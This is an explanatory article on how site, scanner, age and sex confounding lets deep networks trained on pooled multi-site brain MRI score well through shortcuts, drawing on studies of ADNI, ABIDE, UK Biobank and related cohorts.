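# Site, age and sex confounding in multi-site brain MRI deep learning

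## Pooled brain scans and the problem of confounding

Site, age and sex confounding is a source of error in computer programs that diagnose brain disorders from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. It arises when researchers train a program on scans pooled from several hospitals or studies, and the patients differ from the controls (people without the diagnosis) in scan site, age or sex ratio. Because scans contain information about all three, the program can use them to separate patients from controls and score highly while learning little about the disease.

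The usual input is a T1-weighted scan, the standard MRI picture of brain anatomy. The scanner's magnetic field aligns a small share of the hydrogen nuclei in the head, and a radio pulse tips them out of alignment. T1 is the time constant of their return to alignment. It is short in the brain's white matter, longer in grey matter and longest in the surrounding fluid, so a scan timed to show this difference makes white matter bright, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black. The scan is stored as a three-dimensional grid of brightness values, often about one per cubic millimetre. These values have no fixed unit, and the same tissue can be brighter on one machine than on another. Some researchers give a network the whole grid, while others first reduce it to a list of volumes and thicknesses with software such as FreeSurfer.

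### Why researchers pool scans

One hospital rarely scans enough people. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* (Marek and Laumann, 2024) uses height and weight to illustrate the problem. The two correlate at 0.63 among the children of a large American cohort, but a researcher who measured only 25 of those children could find a correlation as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.95. Mental health symptoms correlate with brain measures at about 0.10 at most, and estimating an effect of that size reliably takes thousands of people. No single centre can scan nearly that many patients with a less common disorder. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) points out that a centre also tends to see only a few kinds of patient, so disorder and site tend to be correlated even before scans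 are pooled.

Four cohorts turn up often in this literature:

- The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, or ADNI, has followed normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease since 2004, at more than 60 sites in the United States and Canada.
- The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) gathers scans that separate groups had already made; according to ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*, the first release in 2012 held 539 people with autism and 573 controls from 17 sites.
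- The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study began with 11,863 children aged 9 and 10, by Marek and Laumann's count.
- UK Biobank has scanned 100,000 volunteers at four imaging centres, and repeat scans of 60,000 of them are due to finish in 2029.

*Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) combined 17 studies whose participants differed widely in age. The mean age was 73.6 in ADNI, 62.8 in UK Biobank, 17.1 in the first ABIDE release and 9.9 in ABCD. Combining Alzheimer's patients from ADNI with healthy controls from UK Biobank is likely to introduce differences in both age and scanner between the two groups.

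Pools have meanwhile grown well beyond single cohorts. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lists collections of three-dimensional medical images that grew from about 1,000 images in 2020 to about 300,000 in 2025. The largest is FOMO300k, an MRI collection built from 37 datasets. Unlike a planned multi-centre study, such a collection has no shared inclusion criteria. Kirchhoff and colleagues say the resulting risks include selection bias, where inclusion criteria differ between sources, and prevalence bias, where the proportion of patients differs between sources.

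### Training and scoring a network

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. During training, it computes from each scan a probability for the label, here the diagnosis. A loss function measures how far that probability is from the recorded diagnosis, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training does not specify which part of the image should matter, so the network may use any pattern that lowers the loss.

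A network with that many weights can memorise its training scans, so researchers test it on scans they held back. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of chest X-rays, used 70% of patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. When scans are scarce, researchers commonly use k-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the data into k equal parts, train on all but one and test on the remaining part. They repeat this until every part has served as the test set, then average the scores (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022, *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*).

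Raw accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, misleads when one group outnumbers the other. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, worked with a test set of children's chest X-rays in which 62.5% showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would be right 62.5% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the proportions correctly classified in the two groups:

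$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{patients correctly classified}}{\text{all patients}} + \frac{\text{controls correctly classified}}{\text{all controls}}\right)$$

The program that always answers "pneumonia" gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance. Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is also chance, and 1 is perfect.

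### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A runs a clinic for some brain disease and hospital B mostly scans healthy volunteers. Researchers pool 1,000 scans from each.

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

The two scanners differ slightly in contrast, and the network learns to tell them apart. This is plausible, since Wachinger and colleagues could match scans to their source study, out of 17 studies, with 71.5% accuracy. If the network then labels every scan from hospital A as a patient and every other scan as a control, it is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients and 900 of the 1,000 controls, a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

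Now suppose the disease also leaves a real sign in the brain, visible in 70% of patients and 30% of controls at either hospital. Used alone, the sign gives a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The most accurate rule for these 2,000 people still follows the hospital every time. At hospital A, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of disease before anyone examines the brain. A missing sign multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, which leaves about 3.9 to 1, so "patient" is still the better guess. At hospital B the odds are reversed, and "control" is the better guess even when the sign is present. The sign can therefore change the network's stated probability but not its diagnosis.

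Training rewards a network for recognizing the hospital a scan came from if that helps it predict the label. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Gaël Varoquaux makes the general point that a predictor will use statistical associations of no interest along with the rest.

The hospital in this example is metadata, which *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines as variables that describe the training data but are not direct inputs to the model. For brain scans, these are mainly site, scanner, age and sex. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses "site" to cover the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited.

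The hospital is also a confounder, meaning a variable that influences the image and is associated with the label but is not the disease signal the model is meant to learn. Chyzhyk and colleagues give a similar formal definition, in which a third variable is a problem if it is statistically dependent on both the brain data and the target. Causal inference uses the word more narrowly, to mean a common cause. Wachinger and colleagues give the example of grey hair, which is associated with Alzheimer's disease because age causes both. Hospital A did not cause the disease, so it is not a confounder in this narrower sense, but it still distorts the prediction.

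A shortcut is a cue, such as the contrast of hospital A's scanner, that predicts the label in the pooled data but not in data where the association between metadata and label is different. If hospital A started scanning as many controls as patients, the hospital rule would classify all of them as patients, and its balanced accuracy there would be 0.5. Confounded training data do not always produce a network that relies on a shortcut, because the network may ignore the confounder.

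### Why a random split does not reveal the shortcut

If a random fifth of the 2,000 scans is set aside for testing, the test set will contain, on average, 180 patients and 20 controls from hospital A, and 20 patients and 180 controls from hospital B. The hospital rule scores about 0.90 on it, as it did in training. Ten times as many scans would only make that estimate more precise. Holding out scans at random exposes memorisation, because the quirks of one person's scan do not recur in the next person's, but it does not expose reliance on the scanner's mark, which recurs in the test scans. The 0.90 is a correct estimate of performance on new scans from the same mixture of hospitals and diagnoses.

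Careful stratification does not change this. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling*, a study of autism classification on ABIDE data, balanced its five folds jointly on diagnosis and site to guard against inflated scores. This keeps any one fold from being unusual, but it also gives every test fold nearly the same association between site and diagnosis as the training folds, whatever that association is.

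Vangala and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a classifier on properties of X-ray files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, without the images themselves. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but only 0.496 on the dataset's separate official test set.

Zech and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly pneumonia was associated with hospital in their training data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of their X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health, so ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. They assembled training pools with equal numbers of images from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, changing only how the cases were split between the hospitals. Networks trained on pools with a tenfold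 difference in rates did better than a network trained on a balanced pool when tested on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

*Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures* (Hahn, Mackey and colleagues, 2020) is the closest real counterpart to the two hospitals for brain anatomy. Its 27 sites included some with only patients and many with only controls. Using measurements from T1-weighted scans at five sites with both patients and controls, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.72 under random cross-validation. Adding people from three patient-only sites raised it to 0.91. If the extra data had truly improved the model, the AUC should also have risen at sites left out of training, but there it fell from 0.64 to 0.56, with wide variation between sites.

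Confounding is easy to mistake for leakage, in which the same image or the same person appears in both the training and test data. Leakage is also common. Kirchhoff and colleagues found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs in a collection of 565,000 images, and *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) notes that even different slices from one patient share anatomy and lesion shape. Removing duplicates and keeping each person's scans on one side of the split prevents leakage, but it doesn't remove the confounding in the two-hospital example, where all 2,000 scans can come from different people.

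### Scanner, recruitment and biology

The terms "site effects" and "demographic effects" cover several things that call for different treatment. Some differences between sites come from measurement, including field strength, manufacturer, scan settings and head position. Others come from recruitment, and these would have produced different sets of images even on identical scanners. ABIDE's California Institute of Technology sample has 38 people aged 17 to 56, drawn from a research registry, while its Kennedy Krieger Institute sample has 55 children aged 8 to 12, recruited through schools, doctors' offices and autism events. The autism label also covers different mixes of diagnoses. In the Munich sample, 22 of the 24 people in the autism group had Asperger's disorder, while at Caltech 13 of 19 had autistic disorder.

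Researchers cannot separate scanner effects from recruitment effects in ordinary pooled data, because each site scans its own people on its own machine. To separate them, Yamashita and colleagues sent nine healthy men to 12 sites. Because every site scanned the same men, systematic differences between sites had to come from measurement. The team combined these scans with a larger set from patients and controls to estimate how strongly each factor shifted functional connectivity, the correlation in activity between pairs of brain regions. The typical shift (a standard deviation over 35,778 connections) was 0.041 for measurement, between 0.030 and 0.038 for three psychiatric disorders, and between 0.021 and 0.027 for recruitment. These figures come from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygenation over several minutes, and are a poor guide to the size of the effects in T1-weighted scans.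 But they show that recruitment can matter almost as much as the disorder, and a correction that removed only the scanner's contribution would leave the recruitment effect in place.

Age and sex are different because some of their association with disease exists outside any dataset. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, and old brains look different from young ones, so a network that estimates age from the scan is using a true risk factor. Chyzhyk and colleagues object that a doctor should learn something from the scan beyond the effect of age, which is far cheaper to find out. Recruitment can also exaggerate the natural association or cancel it. Men and boys made up 85% of the first ABIDE release in Wachinger and colleagues' pool, but a lopsided sex ratio is not confounding if it is the same in patients and controls, because sex then carries no information about the diagnosis.

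In the cohort behind *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, risky drinking was more common in Dublin, London and Nottingham than at the sites in mainland Europe, and at most sites it was more common among males. A network could therefore predict drinking from site or sex without finding any effect of alcohol on the brain.

### Partial and complete collinearity

The literature often calls the association between metadata and label "collinearity". In statistics, the word strictly means exact linear dependence, where one variable is a weighted sum of the others. Lu and colleagues use it more loosely for any correlation between metadata and label, from a weak association to a site that fully determines the diagnosis.

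In the two-hospital pool, the correlation between hospital and diagnosis is 0.8. A network that relies on the hospital will misclassify exactly the 100 controls at hospital A and the 100 patients at hospital B, so an analyst can catch it by checking those 200 people separately. Without them, the correlation would be 1. That network and a perfect detector of the disease would then give the same answer for every scan in the pool, so their accuracy scores on it would be identical.

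## How scanners and sites leave a readable mark on a scan

A network can use the hospital as a cue because the hospital leaves a mark on the image. A scanner measures faint radio signals from hydrogen nuclei and computes an image from them, and the mark arises because manufacturers and hospitals make different choices at almost every step. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trace the technical differences to hardware, acquisition settings and later processing.

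### From the magnet to the image

Magnet strength, measured in tesla, affects both contrast and noise. T1 gets longer as the field gets stronger, by different amounts in different tissues, so the same timing gives a different contrast at 1.5 tesla than at 3. In theory the signal-to-noise ratio doubles between 1.5 and 3 tesla, but Buchanan, Muñoz Maniega and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T*, cite a gain of only 25% in clinical practice.

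Buchanan and colleagues scanned the same people, aged about 82, on a 1.5-tesla GE machine and, ten weeks later on average, on a 3-tesla Siemens machine. In the 91 people with usable scans from both, FreeSurfer measured tissue volumes about 6–11% larger at 3 tesla. Brains at that age do not grow that much in ten weeks, so the difference came from the measurement. People's volumes ranked in much the same order on both machines, which is reassuring for a study that uses only one of them. In a pooled dataset, however, a classifier can use a consistent offset to tell the machines apart. Field strength may not account for all of the 6–11%, because the coil, pulse sequence and voxel size (the size of one cell in the image grid) changed too. At least one earlier study found smaller white matter volumes at 3 tesla.

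The head coil is a set of antennas around the head. Each antenna picks up signal most strongly from nearby tissue, so the raw image is brighter near the scalp and fades towards the middle, in a pattern that depends on the coil. Software can correct much of this variation but rarely all of it.

Timing has a more direct effect on contrast. Many T1-weighted scans begin with a pulse that turns the magnetisation upside down. The scanner waits for a set inversion time (TI) while each tissue recovers at its own rate, then reads out the signal, and starts again after the repetition time (TR). If the readout itself did not disturb the recovery, the signal from a tissue would be proportional to

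$$S = 1 - \frac{2e^{-TI/T_1}}{1 + e^{-TR/T_1}}$$

Even small changes in the settings alter the signal this formula predicts. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, compared UK Biobank with Cam-CAN, a study of healthy ageing in Cambridge, and described the two protocols as remarkably similar. Cam-CAN used a TI of 900 milliseconds and a TR of 2,250, while UK Biobank used 880 and 2,000. Assuming round T1 values of 850 milliseconds for white matter and 1,500 for grey matter, the formula gives a white matter signal of 0.35 in both studies, but a grey matter signal about 17% higher in UK Biobank (0.120) than in Cam-CAN (0.103). The real difference will not be exactly this, because the readout pulses also affect contrast, but a change in settings that most people would overlook can alter every grey matter voxel in the same direction.

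Protocols usually differ by more than that. The three Canadian centres in *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI Do Not Differ* all had 3-tesla scanners, and each kept the settings it was already using for its own studies:

| | University of Alberta | Alberta Children's Hospital | Foothills Medical Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Siemens Prisma | GE MR750W | GE MR750 |
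| Coil channels | 64 | 32 | 12 |
| Voxel volume (mm³) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Inversion time (ms) | 900 | 600 | 650 |

Yang and colleagues explain that scanners from two manufacturers can produce different signals even with identical settings, because they differ in the shape of their radio pulses, the way they clear leftover signal between measurements, and the order in which they collect the data. Users cannot see or change most of these details.

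Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained three networks to identify the manufacturer (GE, Philips or Siemens) from T1-weighted scans. The team first removed the skull, evened out gradual changes in brightness across each image, warped each brain to a standard template and normalised its intensities. Average accuracy was still above 98% in three datasets and between 93% and 96% in a fourth. In ADNI2, one of the three, all the scanners were 3-tesla and used the same voxel size. Within both the patient and control groups, average age differed by less than two years between manufacturers. Neither age nor field strength can therefore explain much of the result there.

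Voxel size matters because a voxel on the border between two tissues contains some of each and takes an intermediate brightness. Larger voxels blur more of the thin, folded cortex in this way, which can shift the boundary that software draws around it. The voxel size in the file can also overstate the scan's resolution. In the study by Buchanan and colleagues, the 1.5-tesla scanner collected 192 × 192 points per slice and padded the data with zeros to produce a 256 × 256 image. Zero-filling makes the grid finer without adding detail, so the image is smoother than one measured at 256 × 256.

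Padding is one part of reconstruction, the calculation that turns the measured signal into a picture. The scanner measures spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and converts them into an image with a Fourier transform. To save time, it may skip some measurements and estimate them using differences in how the coil's antennas pick up the signal. It then combines the antennas' signals and may apply filters. These choices affect the sharpness of edges, the texture of the noise, and the faint ripples that appear beside sharp boundaries.

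Scanners can also distort the shape of the head in an image. A scanner locates tissue by making the magnetic field vary steadily across the head, and the image stretches or shrinks where that variation is slightly uneven. Manufacturers supply corrections for this, but Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, used the built-in correction only on GE and Philips scanners. They switched it off on Siemens scanners, where earlier work had found it inconsistent, particularly for the fast two-dimensional sequences of functional and diffusion MRI.

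Warrington and colleagues scanned 20 healthy volunteers on six 3-tesla scanners each, with protocols matched as closely as good image quality allowed, and rescanned nine of them five more times on a single scanner. For almost all groups of brain measures, one person's results varied more between scanners than between repeat scans on one scanner. For some groups, they varied as much as results from different people. T1-weighted measures were less affected than those from diffusion and functional MRI, but they still vary between scanners. Wachinger and colleagues cite an analysis of ADNI, which standardised its T1 protocol across sites. In that analysis, volumes from one person varied about ten times as much between scanners as between repeat scans on the same scanner.

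### Identifying the study from volumes and thicknesses

To test how recognisable these differences are, Wachinger and colleagues borrowed a game called Name That Dataset from research on ordinary photographs. They pooled 35,320 scans from 17 studies and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which study each scan came from. Its inputs were 55 volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses from FreeSurfer, not the images themselves.

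The main test used roughly 11,000 scans, by the counts in the paper, far fewer than the pool contained. The team cut ABCD and UK Biobank to about 1,500 people each so that they would not dominate the other studies, and left out people with a diagnosis so that the classifier could not use disease to identify the study. After training on 70% of the scans, the classifier identified the correct study for 71.5% of the rest. A classifier given only age and sex reached 37.9%, and guessing would have reached 5.9%, or 7.8% after allowing for the unequal sizes of the studies.

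The gap of 33.6 percentage points shows that brain measurements carry information about the study that age and sex do not supply. Wachinger and colleagues conclude that there must be another source of bias, such as measurement. But the gap does not measure how much the scanner contributes to the accuracy, because volunteers also differ between studies in education, health and other respects that the comparison did not include. Subtracting one accuracy from the other is also unreliable. Brain volumes indicate age only roughly, so the classifier may have got less than 37.9% from demographics and more from everything else.

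The classifier's errors suggest that it relied on differences between both participants and scanners. It often confused ABCD, ABIDE and ADHD200 (a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), which all scanned mainly young people. Yet it could usually tell the first ABIDE release from the second, although their age ranges are similar. It hardly ever misclassified scans from the Human Connectome Project, which could be because the project used a single site and protocol or because it had strict admission criteria.

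The experiment may also understate how recognisable a single scanner is. ADNI's scans came from 62 sites but shared one study label, so the classifier could not rely on any one scanner's mark. FreeSurfer's measurements also omit most of the contrast and noise described above, which would be available to a network trained on whole images.

### What preprocessing leaves behind

Glocker and colleagues matched 296 people from Cam-CAN with 296 from UK Biobank by age and sex, so that neither variable could help to identify the study. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners, though different models, with 32-channel coils and 1 mm voxels. The researchers removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned each brain to a template and scaled the intensities to the same mean and spread. A random forest still classified 96.96% of people into the correct study, compared with 50%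 expected by chance. Unrecorded differences between the volunteers may have contributed, but the protocols were very similar and both groups were presumably healthy adults, so the result is strong evidence that scanner differences remain after ordinary preprocessing.

Closer alignment made the study easier to identify. Accuracy was 96.96% with rigid alignment, which only shifts and rotates the brain. Affine alignment, which also stretches and shears the brain to fit the template, raised accuracy to 98.82%, or 11 more people out of 592. The effect was much larger in maps of the probability of grey matter at each point, where accuracy rose from 80.24% (475 people) with rigid alignment to 96.62% (572 people) with non-linear alignment, which bends the brain locally.

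Glocker and colleagues suggest that interpolation may be involved. Moving a brain image onto a new grid means estimating brightness between the original voxels, which causes blur that depends on the layout of the original grid. Alignment may also contribute by removing differences in head size and shape between people. The scanner's effect then falls on the same part of the brain in every image, with less individual variation to hide it.

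Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a deep network to identify which of 41 sites a scan came from. They used 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 12 studies, and 46% of the scans were of people with Parkinson's disease. After training on 80% of the scans from each site, the network identified the site of the remaining scans with 85% accuracy. Accuracy was still 85% when the team repeated the test after histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values in each scan until their overall distribution resembles that of a reference image. Histogram matching can make the total amounts of dark, grey and bright tissue agree, but it does not correct uneven brightness across the head, and it leaves much of the difference in sharpness and distortion.

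For a third test, they replaced the images with deformation maps. To make these, software warps each scan to fit a template and records the logarithm of each small region's change in volume. The maps keep the local size and shape of the brain but discard tissue brightness, image noise and texture. Accuracy fell to 54%, which suggests that much of the site information lay in what the maps discarded.

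The remaining 54% may not all reflect biology. A distorted scan produces a distorted map, and the warping software uses image brightness to align scans, so a difference in contrast can cause a small alignment error that appears in the map as a difference in shape. Age probably contributed too. The network relied on the fluid-filled ventricles and the grooves of the cortex, which both widen with age, and it identified the site for 60% of people aged 60 or over but only 36% of younger people.

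As a check, Souza and colleagues randomly divided the same scans into ten made-up sites. Accuracy fell to chance, about 10%, so the network had not succeeded just by memorising scans. The 85% accuracy is still hard to compare with random guessing among 41 sites, because some sites were much larger than others and the figure is not a balanced accuracy.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer work shows that a classifier can identify the site from a very coarse image. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* tested a simple linear classifier on scans from six ABIDE sites, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. Each voxel was about 14 mm across, too large to show the folds of the cortex. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. The scans still included the skull and were not aligned to a template, so the position of the head and the amount of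 neck visible could have helped. Site can also be decoded from the features of networks with random, untrained weights. When the study removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' features, the site scores kept at least 95% of their value.

*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues, 2026) used all 17 sites of the first ABIDE release, with only one horizontal slice per person. The test set had 90 people from 16 of the sites. Depending on the training run, the networks identified the site with a balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 1.00, where chance is about 0.06. Predicting the site from the outline of the head alone, with everything inside it blanked out, gave 0.73 to 0.86, and predicting it from age, sex and diagnosis together gave 0.22.

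The outline result suggests that site differences involve more than scanner contrast. An outline contains no contrast, but it can reflect voxel shape, head position and the age of the people each site recruited. Islam and colleagues could not separate these causes, and their exact figures are uncertain because they had only 2 to 15 test subjects per site. Classifiers trained on slices adjusted with histogram matching or one of three neural network methods could still identify site, with balanced accuracies from 0.75 to 0.91.

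The problem extends to functional MRI. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that the features two large pre-trained networks compute from functional scans grouped by site. In one dataset, the site whose features were furthest from the rest was the only one with a particular GE scanner that collects data along a spiral path. Most of the other sites used Siemens scanners that collect it line by line.

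### When a readable site becomes a shortcut

These experiments trained classifiers to identify the site, but a diagnostic network benefits from site information only if it helps predict the diagnosis. That benefit can be legitimate. For example, a network that could distinguish the two scanners used by Buchanan and colleagues could correct for the 6–11% difference in volume when assessing whether a brain had shrunk.

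Souza and colleagues showed that a site could be identified, but they acknowledge that they did not show that a disease classifier used the site as a shortcut. A classifier could have done so, because the proportion of people with Parkinson's disease differed between sites in their pooled data. But a network trained on such data could also contain enough information to identify the site without changing its diagnosis when the scanner's mark changed.

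## How age and sex become cues for diagnosis

Age and sex are visible in the anatomy of the brain, so using identical scanners at every site would not remove them from the images. They can also be used to identify the site, and in Wachinger and colleagues' pooled data, age and sex alone were enough to identify the correct study for 37.9% of people.

### Tissue, fluid and head size

From middle age onwards, the brain slowly shrinks. As the cortex thins and the ventricles and grooves widen, dark fluid replaces brighter tissue on the scan, a change a network can easily detect. Alzheimer's disease also destroys tissue, especially in the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which are important for memory. *Convolutional Neural Networks-Based MRI Image Analysis for the Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* describes the tissue loss of normal ageing as similar to that of the disease.

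The most obvious sex difference is that men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, though the ranges overlap a good deal. Stretching every brain to fit a template removes most of this difference but leaves differences in the proportions of individual regions. In children, puberty also complicates the comparison because it changes the brain and starts at different ages in girls and boys.

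Age and sex are unusually easy to predict from a brain scan. In *Computational limits to the legibility of the imaged human brain*, Ruffle, Gray and colleagues (2023) trained 700 models on several types of MRI to predict 25 characteristics of 23,810 UK Biobank volunteers. Their best models identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 99.7% and estimated age with an average error of 2.05 years. The models also predicted weight fairly well, but predicted most psychological traits, blood measurements and common illnesses poorly. If a psychiatric disorder is as hard to detect as those traits, a network will learn to detect age and sex much sooner than the disorder.

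### How well the predictions hold up in other cohorts

Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, tested the same abilities outside UK Biobank. They trained three types of network on 34,918 people from three of UK Biobank's imaging centres, then tested them on its fourth centre, in Newcastle, and on three outside cohorts. Everyone was between 40 and 71 years old. The table shows the results for the best network, a fairly simple one called SFCN. The last column gives the errors of another network, DenseNet, as a rough baseline for no skill, because DenseNet learned almost nothing about age (its estimates had a correlation of 0.02 with true age in Newcastle).

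| Test cohort | People | Sex AUC, SFCN | Age error, SFCN (years) | Age error, DenseNet (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Newcastle | 12,472 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 6.32 |
| Dallas Lifespan Brain Study | 132 | 0.91 | 4.98 | 7.34 |
| Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (healthy controls) | 108 | 0.85 | 5.13 | 6.20 |
| IXI | 319 | 0.87 | 5.81 | 7.29 |

In a group this narrow in age, an error of 5 or 6 years is not much better than guessing. SFCN's error was 58% below DenseNet's in Newcastle but only 17% to 32% below it elsewhere. Newcastle was an easy test because UK Biobank uses the same scanner model and protocol at all its centres. UK Biobank also has its own preprocessing pipeline, while the researchers processed the outside scans themselves, so some of the drop on outside scans may come from software.

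The Newcastle figures are more relevant to confounding, because a random split tests a network on scans like those it was trained on. A network can use age as a shortcut without estimating it precisely. If most of the patients are in their eighties, distinguishing people in their sixties from people in their eighties is enough.

No single region explains these predictions. In UK Biobank, Juglan and colleagues found that SFCN's sex scores correlated at just above 0.4 with the volumes of a few regions, including the lingual gyrus at the back of the brain and part of the cingulate gyrus near the midline. Its age estimates correlated about as strongly with the volumes of the brain stem and the ventral striatum. The sex correlations may partly reflect overall brain size, since a larger brain tends to have larger parts.

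A network not trained to predict age may keep much less of this information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* fitted simple models to the internal features of existing networks, using scans from the first ABIDE release. Features from the middle of the networks explained 36% to 43% of the variation in age, while those from the last stage explained 2% to 13%. Sex was hard to predict from features at any depth.

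### Separating anatomy from contrast

A network could also predict age or sex from the scanner's mark, if one site scanned more women or older people than another. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to measure how much comes from anatomy and how much from the way the scan was made. They used two existing networks to split each scan into two parts:

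- MR-CLIP turns a scan into a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it to match images with their recorded scan settings, so the numbers mainly describe contrast.
- DIST-CLIP produces a version of the image that keeps the shape of the brain and suppresses contrast. Its training makes matching patches of anatomy look alike even when the scans come from different protocols.

The team then trained separate models on the original images, the anatomy images and the contrast numbers. The scans came from ADNI, from OASIS-3 (another study of ageing and dementia, with an average age of 72) and from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), whose volunteers had an average age of 29. These are the balanced accuracies for sex, where chance is 0.50:

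| Training data → test data | Original image | Anatomy only | Contrast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 → OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ADNI → ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| HCP → HCP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| OASIS-3 → ADNI | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| OASIS-3 → HCP | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ADNI → OASIS-3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| ADNI → HCP | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| HCP → OASIS-3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
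| HCP → ADNI | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Within a dataset, anatomy alone predicted demographics as well as the whole image did. Contrast was less predictive, and most of its predictive power was lost in another dataset, although the contrast model trained on ADNI still reached 0.70 in OASIS-3. Avci and colleagues conclude that demographic information comes mainly from anatomy, and the table supports this conclusion.

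Their explanation of the contrast result, that scan settings vary with demographics, is less well supported. The Human Connectome Project used one site and one protocol, so the settings should hardly have differed between men and women, yet contrast predicted sex better there than in either of the other datasets. The contrast numbers probably still carried some information about anatomy, in which case the scanner contributes less than the last column suggests.

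The age results also need to be compared with guessing. If ages follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.8 standard deviations. That is 2.8 years for the Human Connectome Project, where predictions from contrast had an error of 2.77 years and even those from the original images had an error of 2.67. When the team pooled all three datasets, the error from contrast was 5.21 years. Guessing the average age of each person's dataset would give an error of about 5.4 years, so contrast may have supplied little beyond the identity of the dataset, which is already a good guide to age in a pool that mixes 29-year-olds with 75-year-olds.

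Most of the information about age and sex is in the anatomy, so making scanners more alike will not stop a network from using it. Avci and colleagues also warn that suppressing anatomy indiscriminately could remove clinically useful information.

### What happens when sex and diagnosis are linked

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, built a link between diagnosis and sex or race into training data to test whether networks would use it. They trained two types of network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in ADNI. In the skewed training sets, most of the patients came from one group and most of the healthy people from the other. For example, most patients were men and most healthy people were women. The test sets had the opposite pattern. Comparison datasets had the same proportion of patients as the skewed ones,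 but their mix of groups was similar in training and testing.

Performance fell substantially on both sex-skewed datasets, and it fell more for patients than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. Skewing the data by race caused a smaller drop, but ADNI had too few Black participants to make that skew equally severe.

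A follow-up gives the exact numbers for one such training set. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, used this mix of people from ADNI:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 174 | 4 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 2 | 140 |

Labelling every man a patient and every woman healthy would give a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on these people, but 0.50 on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each diagnosis. On such a test set, the network trained on the skewed data did worse in its weakest group than one trained on a more even mix.

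The gap was wider in the same study's chest X-ray experiment, where 9,950 of the 10,000 training images showed either women with fluid around the lungs or men without it. One network trained on these images had a balanced accuracy of 65.6% on balanced test images, but it was correct only 25.9% of the time in its weakest group, below the 50% expected from guessing. The gap may have been wider because sex is easier to identify from X-rays. Networks trained to identify sex were correct for 92.4% of X-rays and 79.3% of brain scans.

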